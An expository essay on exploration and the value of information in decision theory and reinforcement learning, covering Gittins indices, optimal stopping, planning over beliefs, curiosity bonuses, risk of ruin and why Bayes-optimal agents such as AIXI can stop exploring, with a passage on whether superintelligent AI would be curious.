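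The index becomes more useful when the agent has several uncertain options. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it by comparing an uncertain option with an equivalent guaranteed one. If the agent has only one uncertain option and can take a fixed reward instead at any time, the index is the size of the fixed reward that makes continuing with the option and taking the reward equally good. Calculating an option's index requires information about that option alone.

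Scully and Terenin consider an example of the "Pandora's box" problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman introduced. An agent has an open box containing 10 and two closed boxes that cost 1 each to open. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. The agent can open as many boxes as it likes but can keep only one prize.

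If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose A, which improves its expected result by 1 after the cost, compared with 0.6 for B. Because it can open the other box if the first is empty, it should start with B instead. The index of a closed box is the prize in hand at which opening the box would just break even. For A this is 12, because a one-half chance of gaining 2 more is worth the cost of 1. For B it is 13, because a one-in-five chance of gaining 5 more is also worth 1. The expected result is 11.4 if the agent starts with B and 11.3 if it starts with A. The difference comes from the cases where both boxes contain prizes, because an agent that opens A first stops at 14 and never finds the 18.

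Gittins proved that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal for a class of such problems. The options must be independent, the agent must advance only one at a time, and the others must stay unchanged in the meantime. The index also makes the calculation much smaller. With ten options, each with 100 possible states of belief, an agent that plans for all of them together faces 100¹⁰ combinations, while an agent that uses indices solves ten separate problems with 100 states each.

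The theorem's conditions are easy to violate. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) lists an infinite horizon and constant exponential discounting among them, although Scully and Terenin's version also covers undiscounted problems that end when the agent finishes with an option, as with the boxes. The theorem can fail with a fixed number of rounds because the approaching deadline changes the value of every option, including those the agent is not using. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, notes that an index still gives the optimal choice if only one of two options is uncertain, a result that Bradt and colleagues proved in 1956. The index can fail when both are uncertain.

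Banks and Sundaram proved that no index strategy is optimal in general once the agent pays even a constant amount to switch between options, as *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021) recounts. The theorem also doesn't cover correlated options, where trying one changes the agent's beliefs about another, or options that the agent can accept without inspecting them first.

An index can still work well without being optimal. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that the Gittins rule approaches the optimal one as the number of rounds grows. For options with normally distributed payoffs, Lattimore proved that when a version of the rule is adapted to a fixed number of rounds, its loss compared with always choosing the best option grows only with the logarithm of that number. In this version, an option's index falls towards its estimated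 average payoff as the rounds run out, so the agent explores less near the end.

### When results are noisy

In the running example, one trial resolves the agent's uncertainty. When results are noisy, the agent has to decide after each trial whether to pay for another, which is an optimal stopping problem.

In *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, Averbeck (2015) calculated the best strategy for a standard psychological test of this kind. One urn holds 60% orange beads and 40% blue, and a second holds the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one urn, and the player must guess which. The player can pay to see up to 12 beads before guessing. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. On the same sequence of draws, the best strategy was to stop after 11 beads when each cost 0.005, but after two when each cost 0.025.

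A simplified version without the limit of 12 shows why. The player's belief depends only on the lead, which is how many more beads of one color have appeared than of the other. The best strategy is to stop once the lead reaches a certain size. The table gives the result of each stopping rule.

| Stop at a lead of | Chance of a correct guess | Average number of beads | Extra chance of being correct, per extra bead |
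|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 1.0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 3.8 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 77.1% | 8.1 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 83.5% | 13.4 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 88.4% | 19.2 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 91.9% | 25.2 | 0.006 |
| 7 | 94.5% | 31.1 | 0.004 |

As the player becomes more certain, each extra bead adds less to the chance of a correct guess. At a cost of 0.025 per bead, the player should wait for a lead of 2 but not 3. At 0.005, the player should wait for a lead of 6. These figures are averages over whole strategies. The next bead on its own can be worth nothing, as in the first 80% test, so a player who considers only one bead at a time will stop at a lead of 1, even though continuing to a lead of 2 is worthwhile at either cost.

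The horizon determines how many times the player will use the answer. If the same guess decides five equal bets, with no discounting, a bead costing 0.025 costs only 0.005 per bet. The player should then wait for a lead of 6, instead of the lead of 2 that is enough for a single bet.

A player who stops at the right time can still pick the wrong urn, and one who stops at a lead of 2 does so about 31% of the time. In a bandit task, an agent that gives up on a good option after a few bad results gets no further evidence about it, so the mistake can last.

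### How the horizon and uncertainty act in different tasks

Averbeck compared the beads task with bandit and foraging tasks by calculating the optimal behavior in each. For every action, the calculation separated the expected immediate reward from the expected future reward.

In the bandit tasks, uncertainty makes an option more attractive when the horizon is long enough. Suppose an agent has tried one of two options six times and received three rewards, but has never tried the other. If it initially considered every success rate equally likely, it now expects a reward half the time from either option. The untried option is still the better choice because its success rate is more likely to be very high or very low. If the rate is high, the agent can keep choosing that option, and if it is low, the agent can switch back. Averbeck found that this advantage grows with the number of trials left.

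A simple example of Averbeck's follows the same logic. An agent has 100 trials left and an option that gives a reward 70% of the time. A second option gives a reward either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability, and the agent needs ten trials to find out which. Testing the second option and then choosing the better one yields 72.5 rewards on average, compared with 70 for staying with the first. The break-even rule also favors testing. The ten test trials yield 2 fewer rewards on average than the first option would, and the information dividend is 0.05 per later trial, so the test is worthwhile when more than 40 trials remain after it.

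Changes in the environment can reduce exploration or increase it. In one of Averbeck's tasks, new options replaced old ones at random, with a 5% chance on each trial. Raising that chance reduced the value of exploring a new option, because the agent would have less time to use it. In another task, the average payoffs drifted. The agent's knowledge of an option became outdated while it used the other one, so it went back to check from time to time. It checked more often with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 than with γ = 0.90.

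Foraging depends on the horizon but not on learning. In one task, an animal chose between staying at a food patch that was running out and traveling to a fresh one. It knew how much food remained and how long the trip would take, so leaving did not reduce its uncertainty. With discounting, the best strategy was to stay longer when the next patch was farther away. Without discounting and with an infinite horizon, travel time made no difference, because a finite delay does not affect a long-run average.

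An agent that maximizes its average reward over an infinite future would therefore ignore the reward lost to a one-off experiment, however large, if the result permanently increased its later rewards. In a related example, Averbeck compares an immediate reward of 1,000 with an immediate reward of 1, each followed by 1 per step forever. Both options have the same undiscounted average. Averbeck concludes that some form of discounting is always relevant for animals and computers.

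### Learning about one option while earning from another

In the running example, the agent can learn about the uncertain option only by using it. But an investor can research one company while holding shares in another, and a government can study a new policy while keeping the old one. If the agent could have someone test the uncertain option while it took the safe 0.5, it would no longer give up 0.4, and the cost in the break-even rule would be only the price of the test. At a price of 0.1, γ would have to exceed 2/3 instead of 8/9. If the test were free, any agent with γ above 0 would gain from it.

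Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv (2024), in *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation*, analyzed this separation in a continuous-time model. An agent earns from one of two projects and divides its attention between them. Conclusive news about a project arrives at random, at a rate that depends on how much attention the project gets. The agent learns nothing from the payoffs. It must give at least a share α of its attention to the project it is earning from, so α = 1 is the usual bandit problem and α = 0 is complete separation.

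When one project is safe and pays R_L, the agent should earn from the risky one, which pays R_H if good, whenever its probability of being good is above

p̄ = (r + λ(1−α))R_L / ((r + λ)R_H − λαR_L)

Here r is the discount rate and λ is the rate at which news arrives under full attention (the faster of the good-news and bad-news rates, if they differ). With the payoffs of the running example and λ = 10r, the cutoff is 0.08 for α = 1, 0.35 for α = 0.5 and 0.5 for α = 0. An agent with a prior of 0.1 will therefore use the uncertain option if that is the only way to learn about it, but does better to take the safe payoff if it can study the option with even half its attention while earning elsewhere. With α = 1, the cutoff equals 0.1 when λ = 8r, which matches the eight later steps in the undiscounted version of the running example.

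Separation also changes what the agent eventually discovers. In the usual bandit problem, the agent may settle on the worse project and stop learning about the better one. Lizzeri and colleagues prove that with any α below 1, a long-lived agent ends up using the better project, however impatient it is. The result does not extend to a series of agents that each live for a fixed time. Each agent may study a question it can settle quickly and leave a more important one to its successors, who do the same.

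The gain from separation is largest at intermediate discount rates, because a very impatient agent has little use for the information and a very patient one loses relatively little by learning through trial. In the running example, the value of a free test is 4.5% of a fully informed agent's payoff at γ = 0.5, peaks at 8.1% at the break-even point, γ = 8/9, and falls to 0.7% at γ = 0.99.

When both projects are uncertain, no Gittins-style index can tell the agent which one to study. The value of learning about a project depends on whether the news would change what the agent is earning from, and that depends on the other project. Consider three projects, with complete separation and with good and bad news about each arriving equally fast:

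| Project | Payoff if good | Probability of being good | Expected payoff | Rate of news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4 |

If the agent has A and B, it should earn from B and study A. Good news about A and bad news about B each have a probability of 0.1, but learning the first would raise its payoff by 4.6 and learning the second by only 1. If it has B and C, it should study B, since even a good C yields less than the 5.4 it expects from B. If it has A and C, it should study C, because news about C arrives four times as fast. An index would have to rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

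## How short-sighted and far-sighted agents decide

Without an index to simplify the problem, an agent has to plan ahead, and how far ahead it plans can decide whether it ever runs an experiment. The 80% test shows this. As before, the uncertain option is good with probability 0.1, and each test gives the correct answer 80% of the time. The agent now chooses once between the two options and collects the resulting payoff on each of n steps, with no discounting. Before it chooses, it can buy as many tests as it likes at 0.1 each, and testing uses up none of the n steps. Because the choice is final, the agent can't try the uncertain option first and can learn about it only from the tests.

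### Several agents, one test

A myopic agent counts only the immediate payoff. Buying a test costs 0.1 now and the safe option yields 0.5 now, so the agent takes the safe option without testing.

A second agent cares about all n steps equally but looks only one test ahead. No single test result would make it switch, so it values the test at 0 per step, which is 0 in total for any n. It would refuse to give up 0.1 for the test even if the payoff lasted a million steps.

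An agent that looks two tests ahead plans to buy the second test only if the first is positive, so it expects to buy 1.26 tests, at a total cost of 0.126. This plan is worth 0.014 per step, so testing is worth its cost when n exceeds 9.

Another agent plans over all n steps and any number of tests, but assumes that it will learn nothing along the way. In its plan, its belief is still 0.1 after a test, so it takes the safe option and ends up with 0.1 less than if it had not tested. It therefore never tests either.

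The Bayes-optimal agent considers every sequence of results and what it would do after each. If n is small, its best plan is to keep testing until positive results lead by four, and to give up as soon as negative results are ahead. This takes 1.94 tests on average and is worth 0.036 per step, so it is better than not testing when n is above about 5.3.

| Agent | Steps it cares about | Tests it looks ahead | Buys the first test when |
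|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1 | none | never |
| One-test lookahead | n | 1 | never |
| Two-test lookahead | n | 2 | n is at least 10 |
| Three-test lookahead | n | 3 | n is at least 7 |
| Four-test lookahead | n | 4 | n is at least 6 |
| Plans ahead but expects to learn nothing | n | any number | never |
| Bayes-optimal | n | any number | n is at least 6 |

A long objective horizon therefore doesn't produce exploration unless the agent also looks far enough ahead. In this example, an agent that looks two tests ahead instead of one starts testing once n reaches 10. Looking more than four tests ahead doesn't change when the agent starts, although it can change how long the agent continues.

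The agent that looks one test ahead goes wrong only in not buying the first test. If someone gives it a positive result for free, its belief rises to 0.31, and one more positive result would make it switch. The next test is then worth 0.054 per step, so the agent will buy it whenever n is at least 2, and an observer who saw only that purchase might think the agent explores readily.

### Planning over states of knowledge

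A Bayes-optimal agent treats what it knows as part of its situation when it plans. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) describes the standard way to do this, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent chooses repeatedly, and each action in a given state yields a reward and leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. In the Bayes-adaptive version, the agent doesn't know which process it is in, so the state also includes everything it has observed so far. The agent can then plan a test like any other action, as a move from one state of knowledge to another.

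Lidayan and colleagues write that the best agent must "plan through its own learning", and give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where eating brings a guaranteed reward of 21. Moving to a neighboring bush reduces its reward by 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush has better food. A caterpillar with a low discount factor stays and eats. If its discount factor is high enough, it goes to look, because it can foresee that it will stay at the bush if the better food is there and otherwise return to the weed for good.

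Let b be the agent's current belief, R(b,a) the expected immediate payoff of action a, and b_o the belief after observation o. The value of holding belief b is

V(b) = maxₐ [R(b,a) + γ Σ_o P(o|b,a) · V(b_o)]

The agent solves this by working backwards. With the 80% test, its possible beliefs are 0.03, 0.1, 0.31, 0.64 and so on, and it moves up one step after a positive result and down one after a negative. Suppose that n is 20, each test costs 0.1 and the agent allows itself two tests. At 0.64 it would take the uncertain option and gain 0.14 × 20 = 2.8 over the safe one. At 0.31, after one positive result, a second test has a 38.5% chance of moving it to 0.64, so that test is worth 0.385 × 2.8 − 0.1, or about 0.98. At 0.1, the first test has a 26% chance of moving it to 0.31, so that test is worth 0.26 × 0.98 − 0.1, or about 0.15.

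The ladder is short because the agent has only one unknown fact, with two possible values. Most problems have far too many possible beliefs for this method. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) considers K options that each yield 1 or 0 at an unknown rate. The agent's belief depends on how many successes and failures it has seen from each option, so over n rounds the number of possible beliefs grows in proportion to n²ᴷ. Doubling the number of rounds multiplies the number of beliefs by 16 with two options and by about a million with ten.

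Limiting the lookahead reduces computation, but it also stops an agent from starting a series of weak tests. An agent with ten possible experiments, each with two possible results, has 20 branches to consider when it looks one experiment ahead and 3.2 million when it looks five ahead, so designers have a strong reason to keep the lookahead short.

### Agents that leave their own learning out of the plan

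The agent that expects to learn nothing may seem artificial, but planning of this kind is common because it is cheap. Engineers call it open-loop planning. An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions, like a washing machine's program, while a closed-loop plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares the two. The open-loop agent uses

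V_open(b) = maxₐ [R(b,a) + γ · V_open(b′)]

where b′ is the belief it predicts for the next step without any new observation. The type of the uncertain option never changes, so in the running example b′ is simply b.

The difference between the two equations explains why the open-loop agent places no value on information. A closed-loop agent works out how well it could do with each possible future belief and then averages the results, whereas an open-loop agent averages the beliefs first. The average of the possible beliefs after a test always equals the belief before it, so the open-loop plan includes the test's cost but no benefit from it. For n = 1,000, the agent would refuse to pay anything for a perfect test, even though the test would be worth 50 to it.

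The agent can still learn. Wei assumes that it updates its beliefs correctly whenever it receives an observation, so if it happens to see two positive results, it will take the uncertain option. But it never gives up reward to get an observation, and it learns only as a by-product of actions it would have taken anyway.

Wei defines the value of information in a sequence of choices as the gap between V and V_open, and proves that it is never negative. He also proves an upper limit on what the agent can gain at any step by allowing for the next observation:

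R_max/(1−γ) · √(2·IG)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward and IG is the expected information gain, which is how much the observation will shift the agent's beliefs on average. The limit is proportional to the effective horizon, so a far-sighted agent can lose much more reward by ignoring future learning than a short-sighted one can. The limit can be far above the true figure, as with a single 80% test, which has a positive information gain but is worth nothing.

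The opposite assumption can lead to the same behavior. A popular shortcut called QMDP values each action as if the agent will know the true state of the world from the next step onward. In the original running example, where the agent can choose again at every step, an agent using QMDP expects a reward of 0.55 on every later step whichever option it takes now, because it assumes it will know by then which is better. The safe option yields 0.4 more on the current step, so the agent takes it. It learns nothing from doing so, so it makes the same choice on every later step and never explores.

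Wei describes several ways to repair such agents or limit the damage. In one method, the agent acts as if it knew the state when it is fairly sure of it, and chooses whatever will reduce its uncertainty most when it is very unsure. Another method, by Flaspohler and colleagues, plans in open loop only where the value of information is low, which saves computation with little loss.

### Rules that estimate the value of information

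In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999) more directly measure the value of the information each action might bring. The agent samples possible worlds from its beliefs and calculates the long-run value of every action in each. It then estimates how much it would gain from learning the true value of one action. It gains if an action that looked inferior is better than the current favorite, or if the favorite is worse than the runner-up. The average gain is the action's value of perfect information, or VPI, and the agent picks the action with the highest sum of expected value and VPI.

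In the running example with γ = 0.9, the uncertain option has an expected long-run value of 5.05 and a VPI of 0.455, for a total of 5.505. The safe option has an expected value of 5.45 and a VPI of 0.045, for a total of 5.495. The agent therefore tries the uncertain option, which is correct. The rule's break-even discount factor is 0.886, close to the exact value of 0.889.

The rule does well here because one trial is enough to answer the question. Dearden and colleagues call it a myopic approximation, and "myopic" refers to the lookahead, not to γ. The agent assumes that taking an action would reveal its value completely, so it overvalues an unreliable trial. It also considers one action at a time, so it can miss the value of two facts that are useful only together.

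Krueger and colleagues study an agent that receives a reward on every round but sees it only if it pays a query cost, c. Their example is a clinical trial in which measuring each patient's outcome requires an expensive medical test. One more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so an agent that values one query at a time stops too early. The best strategy is to query for a while and then never again. If a query isn't worth its cost now, it can't become worthwhile on the next round, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have less time left to use the answer.

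Their first rule prices a whole run of queries at once. The agent estimates m, the number of queries in a row that it would take to bring its estimate of the second-best option level with the best. It pays for a query if

c · m < α · (expected loss from committing to the best-looking option now)

where the loss covers all the remaining rounds and α is an adjustable constant. We can adapt this rule to the 80% test by setting m to 2 and the expected loss to 0.05n, which is the value of perfect information over n steps. With α = 1, the agent would start testing when n exceeds 4, somewhat earlier than the exact 5.3. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the other algorithms, but its performance held up better when the query cost changed.

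For tasks that repeat in episodes, Krueger and colleagues suggest a second rule, which sets the number of times the agent will pay to see the reward for a given action in a given state:

N = k · E · VOI / c

E is the number of episodes left, VOI is the gain per episode from knowing that reward exactly, and k sets how readily the agent queries. An agent with twice as many episodes left will buy twice as many observations. Multiplying both sides by c shows that its total spending equals k times the value of perfect information about that reward, so with k = 1 it would spend that entire value on queries. A sensible k is therefore below 1 if the estimate of VOI is accurate. The number of queries probably also grows too fast with the number of episodes left, because each repeated observation of the same reward adds less than the one before. Among the 80% tests ordered in advance, the fifth added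 only about a third as much as the second.

The VOI term stops the agent from querying rewards when it can't use the information. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position can't improve any move. A simpler rule that makes the agent observe every reward a fixed number of times would waste queries on that reward.

Krueger and colleagues also let the agent simulate its own future in many possible worlds that fit its beliefs. The agent plays out each complete query strategy in these worlds, including what it would learn along the way, and adopts the one with the best average result. This lets the agent look very far ahead, but it is practical only for comparing a few strategies.

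### Paying the agent to be curious

Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not estimate the value of information. Designers often compensate by adding a bonus to the reward when the agent finds something new or surprising. Lidayan and colleagues interpret these bonuses as corrections for values the agent misjudges. Wei reaches a similar conclusion about active inference, a theory of behavior from neuroscience. Its standard form combines open-loop planning with a bonus for expected information gain, and the bonus partly makes up for what the planning leaves out.

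A bonus for reducing uncertainty can make an agent that looks one test ahead buy the first 80% test. The test reduces the agent's uncertainty by about 0.105 bits, so a bonus of 1 point per bit is enough to cover its price of 0.1. Buying the test is a good decision if n is 20 and a bad one if n is 3, but the bonus is the same in both cases. The bonus also rewards useless information. Lidayan and colleagues describe the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus for seeing what it can't predict gets stuck watching a screen that flips channels at random.

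Their remedy is to base the bonus only on changes in a score, φ, that rates the agent's situation and what it knows. On each step, the bonus is γ times the new score, minus the old score. If the score is bounded, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total over an endless future whatever the agent does. They therefore change what looks best one step ahead without changing which behavior is best overall.

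A good enough score can therefore replace lookahead. Suppose n is 20 and the agent has learned from experience that having one positive result is worth 0.98. It no longer needs to plan the second test, because a 26% chance of 0.98 is worth 0.25, well above the test's cost of 0.1. The agent could get the same estimate from a long calculation or from a trained sense of which situations tend to turn out well.

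### Would an advanced system calculate at all?

People rarely calculate the value of information. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that looking for information is so important to long-term reward that people have come to value it for its own sake, through evolution or development. On this account, boredom is a signal that helps people decide when to explore. There is disagreement about whether a very capable AI system would have anything similar.

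Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, probably wouldn't delight in discovery. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that it would have to investigate what it doesn't understand, but they say that delight is only one way to make a mind do this. The mind could instead estimate how useful new information would be, and investigate when the estimate is high enough.

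Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without curiosity could still learn what is worth investigating, even if nobody can calculate the value of a complete surprise. Someone who digs up an odd-looking patch of dirt out of curiosity may find buried treasure, which no list of likely outcomes would have included. In their account, people's sense of what to investigate comes from evolution, which kept the instincts that worked. A mind without curiosity could draw the same lesson deliberately from past cases. It might always investigate a strange squawk, check discolored soil only when that takes little effort, and adjust the policy as results came in. They add that human curiosity is poorly matched to modern knowledge. The mathematics of lightning bores many students, though it is far more useful than the stories of angry thunder gods that satisfied people for a long time.

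They illustrate the result with an AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years, and all the resources of one galaxy, trying every plausible kind. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never try another. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. It would work hard to find better methods at first and put in less effort as the returns fell, while always using the best method it had found so far.

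The cheesecake example follows the break-even rule. The agent gives up about a billionth of its resources to search, so the search is worthwhile if it improves the cheesecake by more than about one part in a billion. This calculation ignores delay, so the example depends on an extraordinarily patient agent. An agent that discounted the future by just 0.001% per year would give rewards a million years away a weight of about 0.00005, and would have little reason to search for that long before settling on a recipe.

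Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by instrumental calculation, and they are more confident that it wouldn't value human-like curiosity. They allow that a system rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about information, but they think it might replace those instincts with a calculation if it could, because wasted effort would leave it with less of whatever else it wanted.

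Soares makes the same distinction between behavior and motive in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. One reader replied that a superintelligence could plan its way to exploring, but that a system has to become that capable first. A curiosity drive helps a system improve through free play when it has little reward to learn from, so the reader expected capable systems to have one by default. This is a good argument that such systems might start out with the drive, but it doesn't show that the drive would survive once they could plan well, which is the stage Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

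According to a longer reply, training produces curiosity only where it increases reward. Animals need curiosity partly because each one starts life knowing little and can't copy what others have learned. AI systems can share experience across a whole population, so an individual copy may have no use for it. Designers could give each copy a different hypothesis, have it act on that hypothesis without question, and use the successes and failures to update all the copies. Each copy would look closed-minded while the population explored efficiently, so testing one copy's curiosity would reveal little about how the whole system learns.

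People also disagree about whether searching for novelty can beat planning. *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* suggests that if the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley are right, processes that seek novelty will reliably outcompete agents that pursue a fixed goal. A reply on the same page points out that goal-directed agents will also seek novelty, because learning makes them more capable, and that the original argument was about search processes that can't plan far ahead. This fits the 80% test example, where a bonus for information helps an agent with a short lookahead but adds nothing for one that already plans over its future beliefs.

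### A learned sense of what is worth knowing

Calculation alone may also be impractical, because the formula for the value of information needs a list of possible answers and a payoff for acting on each, and in research often nobody can write that list. Experienced scientists rely on what they call research taste, a sense of which experiments are likely to be informative. They develop it by running experiments and seeing the results. Taste doesn't transfer easily, so someone who reasons brilliantly but has never worked with a particular material will have little idea which experiments would reveal most about it. It also becomes outdated as a field changes.

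*Reinforcement learning agency and taste* applies a similar idea to AI, describing exploration as a way to amplify a learned internal evaluator, the part of a system that judges how promising a situation is. Ideally, exploration improves on the evaluator's judgments faster than errors accumulate. The essay argues that language models have steadily improved at proving theorems and writing code but have lagged in long-term research taste.

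The two views are closer than they appear. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a mind with the general concept of value of information could use broad patterns in what has proved useful before, without listing specific answers. An agent would have to learn those patterns from experience, as a scientist learns taste. No agent can look ahead through every possible experiment, so even one that calculates must at some point stop and rely on a learned estimate of what lies beyond. The argument against valuing curiosity for its own sake still holds, because an agent can use a learned estimate purely as a means to its goals.

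When the horizon changes, an agent's behavior depends on whether it reuses an old estimate of the value of information or calculates a new one. Suppose an agent learned that one positive result is worth 0.98 in tasks where n was 20, and then meets a task where n is 5. If it keeps the old estimate, it will run the first test, although no plan of testing can recover the cost when n is 5. An agent that recalculates for the new n will refuse. The opposite mistake could lose more reward. An agent that learned from tasks with n = 5 may have concluded that testing is never worthwhile, and could go on refusing tests when the answer would be useful for a thousand steps.

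## Experiments that risk ruin, and why patient agents may stop exploring

In the examples so far, a longer future gave the agent more reason to experiment, because the answer became more valuable while the loss from experimenting stayed the same. That changes when the experiment could destroy the agent or leave it permanently worse off. The agent then risks its whole future payoff, which grows with the horizon just as fast as the value of the answer.

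### The price of ruin

Suppose that trying the uncertain option ends all later payoff with probability q. If the agent survives, it knows whether the option is good and expects 0.55 on every later step, which is the safe 0.5 plus the information dividend of 0.05. If it never runs the trial, it gets 0.5 per step. A very patient agent can disregard the 0.4 it gives up on the trial itself, so it should accept the trial when

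(1−q)(0.5 + 0.05) > 0.5

which holds when q is below 1/11, or about 9%. The number of later steps multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. An agent with a million steps ahead of it and an agent with a billion have practically the same limit.

A less patient agent also has to recover the 0.4, so its limit is lower:

q < (0.05 − 0.4(1−γ)/γ) / 0.55

| Discount factor γ | Value of the answer | Expected loss from a 10% risk of ruin | Highest acceptable q |
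|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.45 | 8.4% |
| 0.999 | 49.95 | 54.95 | 9.0% |

At a 10% risk, the expected loss is always a tenth larger than the value of the answer, so the gap widens as γ rises and the trial becomes a worse choice. A fixed cost doesn't grow with γ, so even a trial that cost 500 would be worthwhile for an agent with an effective horizon of just over 10,000 steps.

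A patient agent may also refuse a trial that a short-sighted agent would run. Suppose the agent thinks the uncertain option is good with probability 0.6, and trying it carries an even chance of ruin. A myopic agent counts only the immediate payoff, so it takes the option because 0.6 is more than the safe option's 0.5. An agent with γ above 0.5 refuses because the risk of ruin cuts its expected later payoff from 0.8 per step to 0.4.

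The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much reward the agent already gets from the safe option. A very patient agent with the original prior of 0.1 would accept a 47% risk of ruin to test the uncertain option if the safe one yielded 0.1 per step, but only about a 1% risk if the safe one yielded 0.9.

An agent is ruined if it enters a trap, which is any state from which it can never recover its former prospects, even if it still receives some payoff. If the bad outcome left the agent with 0.3 per step forever, the limit on q would rise from 1/11 to 1/5, but it still wouldn't depend on the horizon. The horizon does matter when a setback is temporary, however severe it is. With a 10% chance of 1,000 steps without any payoff, the trial is worthwhile for an agent that doesn't discount if more than 1,108 steps follow it.

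Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity, which rules out traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that this assumption may have misled researchers designing safe exploration, because methods built on it do not account for the failures that matter most.

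An agent has to estimate the risk of ruin from its prior and from indirect evidence. It can't try the action repeatedly and count the failures, because the first failure would ruin it. If it wrongly gives a harmless trial a 10% chance of ruin, it will refuse the trial however patient it is, and refusing produces no evidence that would correct the mistake.

### How a Bayes-optimal agent comes to stop exploring

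An agent can permanently stop exploring even when nothing threatens it. The best-known case is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter defined as the Bayes-optimal agent for a particular prior. This prior gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, and more to those with shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it to study what perfect Bayesian planning would achieve.

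Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, on average over time, in every computable environment. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, and extended the result to agents with an infinite horizon and to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) that the key idea of the proof was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They call this surprising because people usually assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

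A small example by Cohen and colleagues shows how this happens. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never coming, 1/4 to it coming at step 0 (so the second action gives 1 from the start), 1/12 to step 1, 1/24 to step 2, and so on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, trying the second action at step 0 is equivalent to a reward of 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent has to explore early.

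Suppose the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0. It is then 99% sure that the change will never come, and another trial is worth at most 0.46 per step. The agent goes back to the first action and stays there. If the change comes at step 500, the agent collects half of the available reward from then on.

The point of no return can come much earlier than step 100. With γ = 0.9, a trial is worthwhile only if its chance of success is more than 1 in 11. (This equals the limit on ruin only by coincidence.) After a failure at step m, the chance of success can never again exceed 1/(m+3), however long the agent waits before trying again. A failure at step 8 or later therefore ends exploration. With γ = 0.99, the required chance drops to 1 in 101, and the failure must come at step 98 or later to end exploration. A more patient agent keeps exploring for longer, but every constant γ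 below 1 has such a point.

The prior matters even more. If the agent initially assigned a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to the change never coming, and kept the other possibilities in the same proportions, exploration could remain worthwhile until about step 10,000, even with γ = 0.9. The agent reasons correctly in both cases. It stops because it expects another trial to lose more reward than it gains, and after stopping it sees nothing that could change its beliefs.

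### Bursts of exploration

Designers have to make an agent explore more than its own beliefs justify to guarantee that it keeps learning. Lattimore and Hutter define two standards for success. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected payoff approaches the best achievable from its current position in every environment it might face. The weak standard requires only that the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable payoff shrink to zero over its lifetime, so the agent may keep exploring forever as long as it does so less and less often.

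Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that meets the weak standard with a constant γ in every deterministic computable environment. At step t it starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts about log t steps. The bursts eventually outlast any fixed effective horizon, but they take up only about 100 of the first million steps. Between bursts, the agent acts as if it were in the first environment on a fixed list that fits everything it has seen.

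The agent needs to explore in bursts because some rewards come only with persistence. An inferior action might unlock a permanent reward of 1 per step once the agent has taken it 50 times in a row, and single exploratory steps scattered over a lifetime would almost never reveal this reward.

Whether this can work depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter consider a discount function that gives a reward at step k the weight 1/(k(k+1)). At step 1,000, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 1,000 steps, and at step 1,000,000, half lies in the next million. The agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so discoveries that take as long to make as it has already been running still matter to it. Searching for them repeatedly would take up too large a share of its time, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent with this discount function meets even the weak standard.

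They also prove that no agent with a fixed rule for choosing actions can meet the strong standard, because the environment could change after the agent's last long exploration. According to Cohen and colleagues, an agent called Inq meets the strong standard with a constant γ by exploring at random. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero but depends on how much it could still learn, so there is no known last exploration after which a change would go unnoticed.

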